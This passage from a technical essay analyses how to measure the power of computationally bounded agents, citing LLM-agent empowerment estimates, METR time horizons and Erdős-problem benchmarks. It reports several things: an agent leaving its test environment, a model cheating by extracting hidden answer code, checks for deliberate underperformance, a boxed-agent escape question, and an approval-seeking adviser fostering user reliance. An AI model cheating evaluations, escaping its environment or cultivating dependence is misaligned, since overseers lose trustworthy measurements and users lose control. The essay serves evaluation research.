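| Version two, person with one hour | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.02 bits |
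| Version two, person with 24 days | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.89 bits |
| Version two, laptop | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4.09 bits |

Effective empowerment gives the person and the laptop very different scores without a model of how either one chooses actions. But these scores depend on the agent having different goals at different times. A laptop whose goal is always room 7 always does the same thing, so it scores 0 bits, the same as an agent that can't leave the lobby. The score also doesn't depend on whether the agent reaches its goal. A laptop that mixed up the labels and opened room 8 when its goal was room 7, room 9 when its goal was room 8, and so on, would still score 4.09 bits.

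### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied this measure to AI agents built on language models. These agents read and write text, so the same situation can be worded in many ways. A method that counts how often each action leads to each state would treat every wording as a separate state.

The estimator first turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then learns to distinguish the future that followed a given moment from futures taken from other recordings. One part of the estimator uses both the current situation and the agent's action, and another uses only the situation. If including the action makes the right future easier to identify, the action carried information about it. The estimate of that information is the average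 difference between the two parts' scores.

Song and colleagues checked this on two games where they could also calculate the answer directly: a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations. When they reworded the descriptions, direct counting became much less accurate, but their estimator did not.

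The most relevant results for bounded agents come from changing how much an agent can think. When agents were not told to reason step by step before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Ordinary empowerment was unchanged because the same moves were available. Letting agents see their last three responses, rather than none, raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and the agents' average reward fell too. The gap between effective empowerment and its maximum is close to what we want to know about a bounded agent, though it also includes plans that the agent could have found but had no reason to carry out.

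They then tested agents on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. In three of its four domains, the rank correlation between empowerment and average reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though they tested only four models. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents navigated the shop well enough but struggled to reason about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, so scores from different environments may not be comparable.

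Some high empowerment scores had little to do with ability. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its empowerment because it reached many different pages, but it did badly at the tasks. In a customer-service test for a shop, where every model failed nearly all the tasks, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they made up many kinds of invalid commands, and each kind produced a different error message. In the airline version of the same test, where models completed about 30% of the tasks, larger models scored higher on both empowerment and reward. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

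One experiment resembles the keypad building. The agent had to find a username and password on another page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and an invalid one −0.11. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score is an estimation error. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps in the score to detect agents that gain access to more than they should. But this password was written down for the agent to find, so the experiment doesn't test a plan that takes heavy computation.

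### When empowerment guarantees reward

Effective empowerment is useful as a measure of power only if agents that have more of it achieve more. Myers and colleagues prove a link for agents that look far enough ahead:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the agent's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting. J is its average reward across many possible goals, e is about 2.718, and β is the rationality parameter for noisy choices that Heitzig and Potham also use. An agent with effective empowerment E must therefore have an average reward of at least (e/β)√E.

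Song and colleagues outline the proof in two steps. Over a long horizon, an agent's actions can't reveal more about where it will end up than about its goal, because the goal is what connects its actions to where it ends up. The information the actions reveal about the goal is at most the square of β/e times the reward the agent expects. Their reward includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it measures success at ordinary tasks less directly.

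The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states, that the agent can reach every state, and that its mistakes follow the noisy-choice formula. The keypad building breaks the last two assumptions. The proof relies on the agent's starting point no longer mattering in the long run, but an agent in the building stays wherever it ends up. As we saw with Heitzig and Potham's model, choice noise also can't represent the work of factoring a label. Even where the assumptions hold, high empowerment implies some reward, but an agent with low empowerment may still do well. Doubling β also halves the guaranteed reward.

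### Information that an agent can use

Mutual information itself takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody who intercepts them can read them. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all those that a particular observer could run:

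I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains when the best predictor in V is given X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

Decrypting a message increases the usable information in it, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, whereas no calculation can increase mutual information. Mutual information is also symmetric, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that X may be more useful for predicting Y than Y is for predicting X. For example, computing the product of two large primes is much easier than recovering the primes from the product.

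If every six-digit prime is equally likely, the label on room 7 contains log₂ 68,906 = 16.07 bits about the code. The laptop can use all of them within a second, but the person can use only about 0.015 bits in an hour. Version one has no label, so both the mutual information and the usable information are zero. Comparing mutual information with usable information therefore distinguishes ignorance from computational difficulty, which the goal-attainment score could not do.

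Usable information is about prediction, so we have to decide how to apply it to action. It wouldn't help to limit how well the agent can predict the results of its actions. The person can divide any proposed code into all sixteen labels in 16 minutes, so they can easily predict what a given entry will do. The hard part is getting from the outcome they want to the right entry, so the limit has to apply there:

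Usable empowerment(s) = max over programs M within the budget of I(target; S′ | s)

Here someone assigns the agent a target at random, M chooses the actions, and the same program has to work for any labels the doors might have. If every place on the right were equally likely to be the target, the laptop would score 4.09 bits and the person with an hour would score practically zero. Because the measure takes the maximum over programs, it could still count a method the person doesn't know. Effective empowerment is the closest of the measures already described, but it uses the agent's own program instead of the best one, and whatever goals the agent happens to pursue instead of assigned targets.

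### The cost of computing the measure

How hard it is for an agent to find a plan doesn't determine how hard it is for an observer to calculate the agent's empowerment. A caretaker with a list of the codes can see at once that the right side has 17 places, which gives 4.09 bits of empowerment, however long the person with the pencil would need to get into any of the rooms. Empowerment can also be hard to calculate when the plan is obvious.

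*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a simulated world of blocks. An agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava, and a narrow bridge leads to a much larger area. A person would probably notice the bridge immediately, but an observer who samples action sequences at random will usually miss the larger area and underestimate the agent's empowerment. With 12 possible actions at each step, there are about 62 billion sequences of ten actions, and very few of them cross the bridge.

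Their solution is a tree search that spends more effort on first moves that have already led to new states. They tested it in 1,000 random worlds small enough to check every sequence of four actions, which took 22,621 simulated actions. With smaller budgets, improved versions of the tree search chose the most empowering move more often than random sampling did. In the bridge world, with at most 10,000 simulated actions, the best version headed for the bridge in 52% of 100 runs, compared with 2% for random sampling.

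Salge and colleagues say that the calculation uses a complete model of the world and isn't limited to the agent's perspective. If an observer runs it, a low score may just mean that the observer stopped the search too soon. But if the agent uses the search to decide what to do, the simulated actions count towards its budget. The 52% and 2% are then scores for two agents that differ in their ability to find the bridge.

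Keeping a small repertoire can also reduce the observer's computation. Anthony and colleagues' later method stores one sequence for each state, so the computation grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. This doesn't yet help with the second horizon, where the computation still grows exponentially with m.

Learned estimators avoid listing sequences. Song and colleagues trained theirs in about four hours on a single graphics processor, which for WebArena added only about 5% to the cost of recording the agents. Their estimates stabilized after about half of the recordings. But the recordings may miss rare successes. An agent that opens a locked room once in 1,130 attempts has about an 85% chance of never doing so in 182 runs, the number in the main password experiment. Its recordings would then look the same as those of an agent that can't open the room.

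## Estimating what an agent can do from trials at a fixed budget

For most agents, nobody knows the agent's method well enough to calculate what it will find. But we can give an agent a goal and a budget, let it try several times, and record how often it succeeds. Repeating the trials with different budgets shows how the success rate changes with the budget.

In the keypad building, suppose each agent gets one entry at room 7 and the budget is the time it can spend thinking beforehand.

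| Thinking time | Version one | Version two, person | Version two, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 68,906 | 0.15 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,130 | 1 |
| 24 days | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 48 days | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The curves distinguish ignorance from computational difficulty, which a score at a single budget could not do. More thinking raises the chance of success in version two but never in version one. However, experimenters see this difference only if they test large enough budgets. If 100 people had an hour each, they would probably all fail in either version.

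### Making sure the agent tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply to AI the idea of success given trying, and say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that prints random text could print the right answer to any question by chance, but hardly anyone would call that an ability.

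The condition that the agent is trying to do the task excludes results that come from doing something else. If someone tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. Failures can also mislead, because a model may fail after a badly worded instruction and succeed after a better one.

So the tester has to get the agent to pursue the goal, and then check that it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The testers first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They fix failures unrelated to ability and choose the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. When METR (2026) compared two options for this software on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with one of them.

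A capable model might also fail on purpose. For METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the testers had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. The same review caught many cases of cheating.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses what an AI agent can do as the length of the tasks it completes. The calculation has four steps:

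1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people.
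4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which we can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

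The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has k = 0.58 and predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks, so the model can do one-hour tasks by the 50% standard but not by the 80% one. The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take people about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

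A 50% chance of success may be enough if failures are harmless and the agent can try again, though further attempts help less than one would expect from that figure. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts seem unlikely to help much with the tasks it always failed. People fail too, so another option is to use their reliability as the standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does this by finding the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

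*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the time a person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on METR's tasks. Human time would be a poor guide to the difficulty of the labels in the keypad building, which take a person 24 days on average and a laptop a few hundredths of a second. But METR would not call this a 24-day task, because it excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, and 68,906 people could each test one prime.

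The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the set. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, although neither model had changed. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more under timed conditions, so the times for the other 26 were estimates.

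A set of tasks also stops being informative once an agent can do nearly all of them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

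Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set in METR's November 2026 update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

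### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

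| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

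If the goal is to get a pass from the scoring program, an exploit should count as a success because it is a plan the agent found, but it should not count if the goal is working software. Even then, by Harding and Sharadin's standard, the attempt isn't good evidence that the agent can't write the software, because it wasn't trying to and might have succeeded if it had. Counting exploits as failures therefore measures what the agent achieves with its present habits, which may be less than it could achieve with better instructions.

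### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

A time horizon shows how an agent's success varies with task difficulty. METR checks that agents had enough tokens, so the budget should rarely stop them. To see how success varies with the budget, we need tasks on which agents use up their budget.

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones still open in August. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

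A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within given work budgets. It calls a test sound if it passes only outputs that meet the goal, and complete if it passes all such outputs. Lean makes the Erdős test close to sound, since a false proof would have to get past a checker designed to resist cheating. But the test isn't complete, because an AI might find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

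Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost of each solution, so we can work out how many attempts had succeeded by each level of spending.

| Problem | By $100 | By $200 | By $300 | By $700 | By $1,500 |
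|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With a budget of $100, only problem 74 would have looked solvable. The figures in the last two columns are minimums, because some failed attempts may have stopped before spending that much.

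These curves are also rough because the agent could check how much of its budget was left and paced its work accordingly. An attempt that succeeds after spending $150 out of $1,000 might have gone differently with a limit of $150. The official run had a similar problem because the agent saw the wrong costs. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. When the agent had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160. They later corrected the scores by excluding a $405 solution to problem 1, but they acknowledge that an agent with accurate information might have behaved differently.

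METR has tried a budget curve for tasks where success is a matter of degree. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the agent is the better value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, very uncertainly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

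### What a failed trial shows

A verified success proves that the agent can find a plan within the budget. On this basis, *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) records that a policy can reach a goal if it does so even once in a set of simulations. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible for a language model only if the model's chance of success exceeds a fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses.

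Failures are weaker evidence than successes. An agent with a 63% chance of success still fails three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a 39% chance fails six times in a row about as often. Even a very long run of failures shows only that this agent rarely finds a plan with these tools and this budget. A plan may still exist, and a different method might find it.

For example, GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the 63 Erdős problems it never solved. But by 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the full set of 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so at least 12 of those 63 were solvable. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a single release of more than 700 proofs.

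### From success rates to a measure of power

Trials can supply the goal-attainment probabilities that Heitzig and Potham's measure needs. With their recommended exponent of 2, and ignoring the discount for delay, we can estimate an agent's power from a random sample of goals:

Power ≈ log₂ N + log₂ (average of C² over the sampled goals)

N is the number of goals in the whole population, and C is the agent's chance of attaining a goal within the budget. N cancels out when we compare two agents, or two budgets, on the same population.

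The formula needs a success rate for each goal, not an overall average. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, the average of C² is 0.25. If it always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third and half the time on the rest, as GPT-5 roughly did near its horizon, the overall success rate is still 50% but the average of C² is 0.42, which adds 0.74 bits. Squaring a success rate estimated from only six attempts would overstate C² on average. A better estimate is the proportion of pairs of attempts in which both succeeded, since C² is the chance that two independent attempts both succeed.

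Trials that miss a rare success barely change this score, because a small chance becomes negligible when squared. Those trials would still mislead someone who wanted to know whether any of a thousand burglars would get in.

Power depends on the situation as well as the agent. To find out whether a person has more power on the left or the right of the building, we would have to run trials from both sides. Benchmarks usually start every agent from one standard situation, so we can use them to compare agents but not the situations an agent might be in.

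Sampling the goals is harder than running the trials. We need to define a population of goals and draw from it at random, rather than choose tasks that seem interesting or easy to score. The Erdős problems are a personal selection, and seven of them concern the same kind of number set, so a single insight might solve all seven. METR said it learned from updating its tasks how important it was to define the distribution it wanted to measure.

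An agent's average success rate can depend heavily on how many goals of each kind are in the population sampled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research work without help. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

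In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its horizons don't carry over to other fields. These are strong reasons not to treat a time horizon as a general measure of ability. The remedy is still to run trials, but on goals that people actually have, including ones where only a person can judge success.

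## Checking the measure against its purpose

Trials can supply accurate success rates, but a measure may still turn them into a misleading score. The simplest way to check for this is to try the measure on small cases where we already know how the score should move. The keypad building suits this because we can change one thing at a time.

| Change to the building | What the score should do | A measure that fails |
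|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on computation | Approach the score of an unbounded agent with the same information | Effective empowerment: still 0 bits for a laptop that always wants room 7 |
| Put longer primes on the labels | Fall, if the budget stays the same | Context-free empowerment: 4.09 bits for primes of any length |
| Chalk the codes on the doors | Rise for any agent that couldn't find them | Ordinary empowerment: 4.09 bits before and after |
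| Give the person a calculator | Rise in version two but not in version one | A limit of six keystrokes: 4.09 bits with or without it |
| Add a useless keypad beside the four open doors | Stay about the same | Goal attainment with choice noise: falls from 2 bits to 1 |

### More computation, a code or a calculator

The unbounded agent in the first check must have no extra information. Such an agent still scores practically zero in version one with a single attempt. If a measure rose to 4.09 bits in that case as we gave the laptop more time, it would fail to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computing time.

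A bounded score can also be higher than the unbounded one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves that giving an observer more predictors to choose from never increases its uncertainty. But usable information is a difference between two uncertainties, and that difference can shrink as the observer improves. Suppose an observer can predict a fair coin toss only by giving 90% to heads or 90% to tails. Before seeing the coin, it is confidently wrong half the time, so its average uncertainty is 1.74 bits. After seeing the coin, its uncertainty is 0.15 bits. The usable information is therefore about 1.6 bits, although a fair coin toss carries only 1 bit. A score is therefore worth checking at several budgets, not only in the unbounded limit.

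A code helps with both ignorance and difficulty, while a calculator helps only with difficulty, so comparing the two gifts shows which obstacle a measure responds to. In five days, the person in version two can test 7,200 primes by hand, which gives 0.23 bits on the right side under Heitzig and Potham's measure with an exponent of 2. A calculator that lets them do ten divisions a minute raises this to 4.09 bits, because they can test every candidate. In one hour, the calculator improves their chance of finding a code from 1 in 1,130 to 1 in 115, but the score still rounds to 0.00, so the test has to use a time budget at which the gift could matter.

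As with success rates in trials, measuring at a single budget may not be enough to tell the obstacles apart. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what a bounded observer can learn from data. The measure counts a pseudorandom number generator's output as random for an observer without the time to predict it, even though a fixed procedure produces every digit. That is right for the observer's present budget, but truly random digits would look the same.

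### When an extra option lowers the score

The useless keypad in the table connects to nothing, so entering any of its million codes uses up the agent's only move and leaves it in the hallway. We can model the person's choices with β = 13.8, which gives them an even chance of picking one right code out of a million. With the useless codes among their options, the modeled person takes the door they want only half the time, and their score falls from 2 bits to 1, even if we count the hallway as a fifth place they might want to be. A real person would ignore the keypad and walk through the door.

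Sometimes the measure should fall when options are added, though. A person who has to pick from a hundred similar items may do worse than one who picks from nineteen. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* requires that an observer can always ignore evidence, which guarantees that extra evidence never lowers the score. We could make the same assumption about options, but it is reasonable only when the agent can easily see which ones to ignore. Trials with and without the extra options would show whether they make the agent do worse.

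How a measure should respond to a new option also depends on the measure's purpose. If the option tempts someone into wasting their hour, a forecast of what they will achieve should fall, but an estimate of what they could achieve if warned should not.

### Does a boxed agent gain power by leaving?

Rob Miles asked whether an agent that can think of a good escape plan already has the power it would have outside its box. TurnTrout answered that an agent with consistent beliefs gains or loses power when something surprises it, but shouldn't expect to gain power on average, because its present power already includes whatever it expects to do later.

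Theorems about unbounded agents give much the same result. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that without discounting, no action leads to more POWER than staying put. The agent can already do anything it could do after moving, because it can move first and the delay doesn't matter. With discounting, POWER can differ, but Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step in and out of a box at will and rewards run from 0 to 1, its POWER inside and outside differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

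For a bounded agent, the answer depends on what it can work out in time. Suppose the agent starts in a cell whose lock has a label like those in version two. The door leads to the four open rooms, and the agent can't return to the cell once it leaves.

| Agent | Score in the cell | Score just after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, one second | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Person, one hour | 0.00 bits | 2 bits |
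| Person, 48 days | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |

The laptop loses a little by leaving, because it gives up the option of staying in the cell. The person with an hour gains 2 bits if somebody lets them out. If they instead spend 48 days on the label and then find the code, their score for the next hour rises from 0.00 to 2.32 bits as soon as they learn it, while they are still in the cell.

"Power" can mean power now, which is what the agent can bring about with what it has already worked out, or power after learning, which also includes what it could work out or be taught in a stated time. Both are useful, but anyone reporting a score has to state when the clock starts and whether learning counts towards the budget. A complete score would be "2.32 bits within 48 days, including the time to find the code".

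TurnTrout's rule about expectations holds for POWER, which is an average, but not for every measure. Suppose a caretaker will toss a coin tonight and, if it lands heads, write all sixteen codes where the person can see them. The person can't find a code alone, so they have an even chance of entering whichever locked room they want, which gives 2.32 bits by Heitzig and Potham's formula. Tomorrow they will have either 4.09 bits or none, an average of 2.04. That average is 0.28 bits lower than tonight's score, although the person's prospects are the same. POWER, by contrast, is 0.72 tonight and still averages 0.72 tomorrow.

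### Choosing which way to be wrong

Any estimate of what an agent can find will sometimes be wrong, so whoever uses it should decide which error does less harm. Someone judging a threat should overestimate. If a landlord wrongly assumes that burglars can work out every code, the landlord just buys some unnecessary locks. Someone protecting a person's control over their own life should not count plans that the person can't find. Otherwise they may leave a tenant stuck in the lobby because they assumed the tenant could work out the codes to sixteen doors.

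The same measure can therefore be sensible for the landlord but useless for the tenant. One example is a limit of six keystrokes, which gives everyone 4.09 bits on the right side. Another is adaptive ability, which allows an attacker to arrive with the code already written into a program.

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the opposite problem. It assigns 0.00 bits to a person with an hour, which is a fair description of what the tenant can do. But the landlord also has to consider that if a thousand burglars each spend an hour on room 7, working independently, there is about a 59% chance that at least one gets in.

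However, underestimating people is not always the cautious choice. To find out how much an assistant has helped someone, we subtract what they could do alone from what they can do with it. If we underestimate what they could do alone, we credit the assistant with abilities they already had. It is therefore safer to err high when estimating what they could do alone, and low when estimating what they can do with help.

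### Borrowed computation

An agent can also use outside computation. If the laptop factors the label and reads out the code, the person can enter room 7 within a minute. Their success has risen greatly, but it now depends on the laptop.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI adviser, or "oracle", that can only talk. In each round the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes as they go:

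next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and after a year can't work out the route alone.

He sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on how likely different goals are, since the person has one set of preferences.
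- It must measure steering, not luck, so an agent doesn't count as powerful merely because good things happen to it.
- It must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person always obeys.
- It must allow subtraction, so that the person's loss is a number.

POWER fails the first two requirements, because a state where rewards arrive whatever the agent does has high POWER even though the agent isn't steering anything. Oberman thinks empowerment fails the last requirement, because a loss in bits doesn't show what the person can still get, judged by their own values. His own working score still partly counts luck, since someone who gets what they want whatever they do can also "guarantee" a high value.

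He defines power separately for the person and the adviser because he asks a different question about each. Human power is the value that the person can guarantee, however bad the adviser's messages are, by following a policy of their own that ignores them. Oracle power is how far the adviser could push the person's course away from what it would have been, for better or worse. He calls the question about the person "welfare-shaped" and the one about the adviser "threat-shaped", the same asymmetry as between the tenant and the burglar.

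Oberman first shows that greater reliance never increases what the person can guarantee and never reduces what the adviser can do, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes telling the person to carry on as they were. The person's loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)² when rewards run from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 5 out of a possible total of 10, so a small influence in each round can add up to a large loss.

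The second result concerns an adviser that seeks approval. In one example, a message that builds reliance gets 0.1 less approval now but up to 0.01 more in every later round, because people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. If each round of delay reduces the value of approval by 5%, the later gains total 0.097 over fourteen rounds and 0.102 over fifteen. If reliance also returns to zero between sessions, the adviser's best strategy is therefore to build reliance in a session of 16 rounds but never in a session of 15.

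This also explains why some safeguards fail. Checking at launch that the person ignores the adviser doesn't limit what they can lose later, because the adviser's messages change ε. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of their guarantee they can lose, and short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes the harm if the adviser has already talked the person into a bad position.

The model is deliberately simple, and the evidence that real assistants behave like this is only indirect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that severe forms of potential disempowerment were rare as a share of use but could still occur thousands of times a day. It warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines their long-term power.

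Good advice can do the same. If the adviser always tells people to do what they would have done anyway, those people get results as good as before. But the value they can guarantee in each round still falls from 1 to 1 − ε, because they could not resist if the advice changed.

Neither of Oberman's definitions limits computation, so both can overestimate power. Oracle power covers every possible series of messages, including ones that no adviser could work out. That overestimate is cautious when judging a threat. Human power covers every policy the person could follow, and overestimating it is a mistake when the aim is to protect them. In version two, one such policy is to enter the correct code for room 7, so the unaided person's guaranteed success is 1 under the definition. If they start following the laptop half the time, the guarantee falls to one half and they appear to have lost a great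 deal, even though with only an hour and a pencil they had almost no chance of succeeding unaided.

We can fix this by using the person's own method in place of the best policy, and then reporting three figures:

| Person with one hour, following the laptop half the time | Chance of entering room 7 |
|---|---|
| Alone, before relying on the laptop | 1 in 1,130 |
| With correct codes from the laptop | about 1 in 2 |
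| With wrong codes from the laptop | 1 in 2,260 |

Advice has multiplied their success by more than 500, but almost all of that success now depends on the laptop's output. The person's unaided success also needs remeasuring from time to time, because skills fade with disuse. Oberman's accounting omits this loss of skill, which he says neither caps nor short sessions would prevent.

He also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. This matters when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. The person can test any code the laptop suggests with a single division, so the laptop can't trick them into entering a wrong one if they check. But it can still withhold codes. If it reveals only the code for room 8, the person can choose only between room 8 and the lobby, which is 1 bit instead of 4.09.

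### What a system does when it maximises the score

A measure that works well for observing power may work badly as a goal for an AI system. Heitzig and Potham designed theirs as a goal, and they use small mathematical models and informal arguments to predict what a system pursuing it would do. They haven't yet tested these predictions at scale with real people.

Some of the predictions are encouraging. The system has a reason to give people useful information and teach them skills, because people who understand their situation attain more goals. Ordinary empowerment gives it no such reason, because it assumes that people already choose perfectly. Heitzig and Potham note that if a person's rationality varies with their situation, the system has an incentive to bring about situations where they decide better. It could do this by explaining a difficult decision, but it could also spare them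 the decision, since people make fewer mistakes when there is less to get wrong.

Four kinds of help for the person with an hour in version two show how easily a score can hide such differences.

| What the assistant does | Score now | After the assistant leaves | Alone in a similar building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives them a pocket computer and teaches them to factor labels | 4.09 bits | 4.09 bits | 4.09 bits |
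| Chalks the codes on the doors | 4.09 bits | 4.09 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Takes the locks off | 4.09 bits | 4.09 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Opens whichever door they ask for | 4.09 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.00 bits |

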